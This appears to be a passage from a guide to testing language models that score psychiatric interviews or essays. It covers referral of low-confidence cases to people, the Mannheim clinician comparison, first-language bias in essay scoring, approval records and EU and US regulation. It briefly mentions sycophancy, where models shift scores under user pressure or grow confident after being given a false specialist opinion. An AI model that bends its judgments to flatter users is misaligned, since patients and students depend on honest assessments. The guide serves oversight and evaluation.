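| Confidence below 95% | 50% | 94% | 30 | 150 |

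Referring the quarter of cases where the model's confidence is lowest leaves 75 errors in the rest, compared with about 135 if the quarter were chosen at random. Catching each additional error takes more staff time as more cases are referred, because the model is wrong on more than half of the first 100 referred cases but on only 45 of the last 250.

A very high accuracy figure can also be misleading if the model handles few of the cases. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports one test in which the system was 97% accurate on the cases it kept, but it kept only 14% of all cases.

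Schools have used referral for years. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes how the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an older scoring program, sent essays it was unsure about to human raters. In later work on short answers, referral removed every serious scoring error from about half of the test data. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes a system whose developers used a separate set of answers to choose a cut-off for referral that would keep errors below a limit.

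The confidence cut-off below which a case goes to a person has to suit the model. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking a model to state its confidence gave better calibration than sampling several answers, but that the stated values clustered near the top of the scale. A cut-off of 80% might therefore refer almost no cases. It is safer to decide how many cases staff can review, then set the cut-off to refer that number.

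The model's confidence should also depend on the evidence. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested this by having a diagnostic system repeat its work without the patient's history, and again with the results that had confirmed the disease changed to normal. A tester can do the same with an interview by deleting the passage about sleep. If the model remains just as confident in its sleep score, its confidence is a poor guide to whether the interview supports that score. The tool should use the model's confidence from the neutral request, because when the prompt included a specialist's false opinion, the radiology chatbots were about as confident when wrong as when right.

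The reason for low confidence in a score affects what the reviewer needs to do. If the model misunderstood an answer, a clinician can read the transcript and correct the score. If the interviewer never asked about sleep, the clinician has no better basis for a score than the model had, so someone has to ask the patient.

A person can still get referred cases wrong. With the 85% cut-off, a clinician receives 250 of the harder cases. If the clinician gets 210 of them right, the 40 errors add to the 75 in the unreferred cases, and overall accuracy is 88.5%. Reviewers may do worse than expected. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. An organisation should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on referred cases.

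If the review queue also includes some cases the model scored confidently, unmarked, reviewers aren't told which cases it was unsure about. Their reviews can also be used to estimate how often the confident scores are wrong. If reviewers find 10 errors in a random sample of 100 of these cases, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 17%.

No cut-off catches the 30 errors that the model made with at least 95% confidence. Some cases should therefore go to a person regardless of the model's confidence, such as any interview that mentions suicidal thoughts and any reply without a valid score.

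### The Mannheim comparison with clinicians

A model can also mark an item as not assessable when there is no basis for a rating. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, gave ten models and 108 clinicians this option. The study used three interviews of about half an hour in which a trained actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. Raters marked each of 100 features, such as blunted affect, as absent, present or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists who teach the rating system agreed on the reference ratings, after spending about three hours on each video.

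| Interview | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Clinicians, average | Clinicians, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 81% | 87% | 79% | 36–89% |
| Mania | 76% | 72% | 68% | 37–83% |
| Schizophrenia | 60% | 58% | 58% | 36–79% |
| All three | 72% | 72% | 68% | 36–89% |

These two models were the best of the ten, which averaged 61% in the same set-up. None of the differences between GPT-5.1 and the clinicians was statistically significant after correction for three comparisons.

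The clinicians watched the videos, while the models received transcripts. Nine of the 100 features, such as restlessness, depend on how the patient looks or sounds. GPT-5.1 rated these features "not assessable" 17 times out of 27, while that was never the clinicians' most common rating for them. The model also used the rating more often than the clinicians for the other features (19.4% compared with 11.4%).

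About half of GPT-5.1's "not assessable" ratings disagreed with the experts. But the experts had seen the videos, so some of these ratings may have been correct for someone with only a transcript. A "not assessable" rating would be a sensible reason to refer the feature to a clinician who has seen the patient. The model also mistakenly rated a feature present or absent in 33 cases where the experts considered it not assessable, compared with 44 cases for the clinicians' most common rating.

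The study does not show that the best models equal experienced psychiatrists. About 71% of the clinicians were doctors still in specialist training, and half of the sample had three years or less in psychiatry. Only 3 to 9 board-certified clinicians rated each video. *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, the Central Institute of Mental Health's own summary, also states that there were too few experienced specialists for a reliable comparison. The people in the study with the most experience of the rating system set the reference, so the models could not have scored higher than those people.

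The 68% is also the average for individual clinicians, whereas GPT-5.1's figure comes from a majority vote of three runs. Taking the clinicians' most common rating for each feature gives 231 correct out of 300 (77%), compared with 216 for GPT-5.1. A hospital can't ask 40 clinicians to rate every patient, but this result shows that much of the average clinician's error was individual variation, which pooling removes.

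The study also used only three interviews. All the ratings from one interview depend on the same actor, conversation and condition, so the 300 ratings are less informative than 300 independent ones would be. Another patient with schizophrenia might have been much easier or harder for the models to rate. Lenz and colleagues chose the best model and settings using these same interviews, and they acknowledge that this makes the results look better than they would on new ones.

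The researchers then simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. Its rating was right in 69% of disagreements about depression, 71% about mania and 52% about schizophrenia. Picking one of the two clinicians' ratings at random was right 41–46% of the time. No clinician saw the model's rating, so the simulation does not show whether clinicians would accept its correct ratings and reject its wrong ones.

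### Differences between groups

A model can give one group lower scores without being less accurate for that group. Suppose human raters give two groups of pupils average marks of 600 and 520, while a model gives them 580 and 500. The groups are 80 points apart either way, and the model's marks are 20 points too low for both. If the model gave the second group 470 instead, its marks for that group would be 50 points too low. A fairness test measures this difference in error between the groups.

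*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested for such differences with 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, including 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The scoring model was a version of Gemma 3 trained on 480 other TOEFL essays. Human raters had scored the test essays from 1 to 5, but the public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay. The model put 77.8% of the essays in the right band and was off by more than one band on only two.

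| | German speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that human raters placed in the high band | 61.2% | 17.1% |
| Model agreed, all essays | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Model agreed, medium essays | 63.6% | 91.9% |
| Model agreed, high essays | 85.6% | 51.6% |

The first row shows only a difference in score. The second suggests that the model is slightly more accurate for Japanese speakers, but the last two show that its errors run in opposite directions for the two groups. The model rated nearly half of the Japanese speakers' high essays as medium, and it rated many of the German speakers' medium essays too high. A university that required a high band would wrongly reject a much larger share of the good writers among Japanese speakers than among German speakers.

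Within each band, essays by speakers of the four European languages scored 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on average than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The mix of languages in the training essays did not explain the gap. Gayed suggests that the model may be responding to features of a writer's first language that should not affect the score, or may be detecting real differences in writing quality within the broad bands. For example, the medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, so German speakers in that band may write better on average than Japanese speakers.

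The published figures give some support to the second explanation. Ranking the 11 language groups by the share of their essays that human raters placed in the high band gives almost the same order as ranking them by how generously the model scored them within bands (a rank correlation of about 0.96). Human error would produce some of this pattern even if the model were fair. Most German speakers' essays are in the high band, so a German speaker's essay in the medium band is more likely than a Japanese speaker's to be a good one that the raters scored too low.

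But a biased model could produce the same order. If it had learned that essays with typically German phrasing tend to be good, it would reward the phrasing itself, and a strong Japanese writer would lose marks for lacking it. Telling the two explanations apart requires the original human scores or new ratings of a sample by people who do not know the writers' first languages.

A test of group differences should compare people with the same reference score and measure both the average error and the number of wrong decisions at the cut-off. The tester should choose the groups beforehand and report how many people are in each. The model agreed with the raters on only 3 of the 15 low-scoring essays by German speakers, but with so few essays the true rate could be from about 7% to 45%.

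The groups to check can include sites and medical conditions as well as demographic groups. In a study of interviews with 373 people, most of them at high risk of psychosis, Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues found that models' performance differed little across most demographic groups but varied more between sites. The method for referring cases to a person needs the same check. *OmniMed-Jev* cites research in which a model's calibration looked good overall, but letting it abstain was harmful for under-represented conditions.

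### The approval record

The organisation should write down what it will accept before it sees the results. A school that finds its model wrongly fails 12% of good essays may otherwise decide that 12% is tolerable. An approval record can be a few pages long and should contain:

- **Intended use.** Who will be assessed, with which scale and in which language, what will happen as a result of the score, and which uses are not allowed.
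- **Error limits.** The largest acceptable errors, and what the organisation will do if the model exceeds them.
- **Results by group.** The errors and sample size for each group.
- **Pressure-test results.** How far scores move when the user gives an opinion, compared with a neutral repeat, and whether the model accepts new facts.
- **Human review.** Which cases go to a person, what that person sees, how long they have, and who can overrule the score.
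- **Version and retest date.** The exact model, prompt and settings, the results on the anchor cases, and when the next test is due.

The limits should depend on what a wrong score can do. These examples are only illustrative:

| | Practice feedback on essays | Screening for depression | Exam mark that decides a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error limit | Average error of at most 0.75 points per trait on a 6-point scale | Sensitivity of at least 0.90, with the confidence interval above 0.80 | No more wrong passes or wrong fails than a second trained marker |
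| Groups | No group scored more than 0.3 points too low | Sensitivity limit met in every large group | Wrong-fail rates within 5 percentage points of each other |
| Pressure | A plea for a higher mark raises scores by at most 0.2 points | A clinician's stated expectation moves at most 2% of patients across the cut-off | No opinions or earlier marks reach the model |
| Human role | A teacher answers questions about the feedback | A clinician sees everyone flagged and a sample of the rest | A trained marker scores every essay, and another settles disagreements |

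Students can ignore poor practice feedback and try again, so fairly large errors are acceptable as long as nobody records the score as a mark. In screening, sensitivity comes first because a missed patient may get no help, while a false alarm usually leads only to an extra interview. The organisation also needs to limit false alarms to a number its clinicians can handle.

Someone who wrongly fails an exam may lose a university place, so this limit applies to wrong decisions rather than average error. A good average result is not enough to let the model decide alone. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, but recommends that people remain responsible for the final decisions.

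Testing a model against strict limits requires large samples. A model that finds 63 of 70 people with depression has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a confidence interval of about 0.81 to 0.95, which just meets the screening limit. If 20% of the patients are depressed, the tester needs about 350 rated cases to include 70 of them. The tester needs nearly 700 essays from each group that deserve a pass to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-fail rates of 10% and 15%. An organisation that cannot get that many essays should not claim that its model treats the groups equally.

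Human sign-off gives little protection if the reviewer usually accepts the model's score. *OmniMed-Jev* cites several studies in which people relied on a model's advice even when it was wrong. Reviewers are less likely to do this if they score the case before seeing the model's score. The organisation can also add cases with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

The retest date should fall before the supplier withdraws the approved version, and the retest should happen sooner if the set-up or the group of people assessed changes.

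### Laws and professional standards

The EU's AI Act treats many assessment systems as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned or determine the level of education someone should receive. In employment, they include systems that evaluate job candidates or employees' performance. Suppliers must manage the risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use such a system must monitor how it works and assign competent people to oversee it.

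These duties were originally due in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Medical-device law may apply regardless of what the AI Act requires. In both the EU and the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. US law exempts some tools for clinicians if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A hospital that builds a depression-rating tool on a general chatbot should check whether it has taken on a manufacturer's duties, because the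 supplier may not have intended the chatbot for diagnosis.

In November 2025, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed generative AI devices for mental health and, according to Niculescu, named sycophancy as a specific risk. The committee cannot make rules, but a developer that plans to seek FDA approval for such a device has good reason to include pressure tests in its evidence.

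The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from three American professional associations, call for evidence of validity, reliability and fairness for each intended use of a score. A depression score validated for research therefore needs new evidence before a clinic uses it to choose treatment. Researchers who publish their results can follow TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for studies of language models in health care, or STARD-AI, which covers the diagnostic accuracy of AI systems.

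None of these laws or standards sets a general maximum error for a model that rates patients or marks essays. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which suppliers of high-risk systems must state in the instructions. A buyer can compare that figure with its own limits, but still has to test the system on its own cases.
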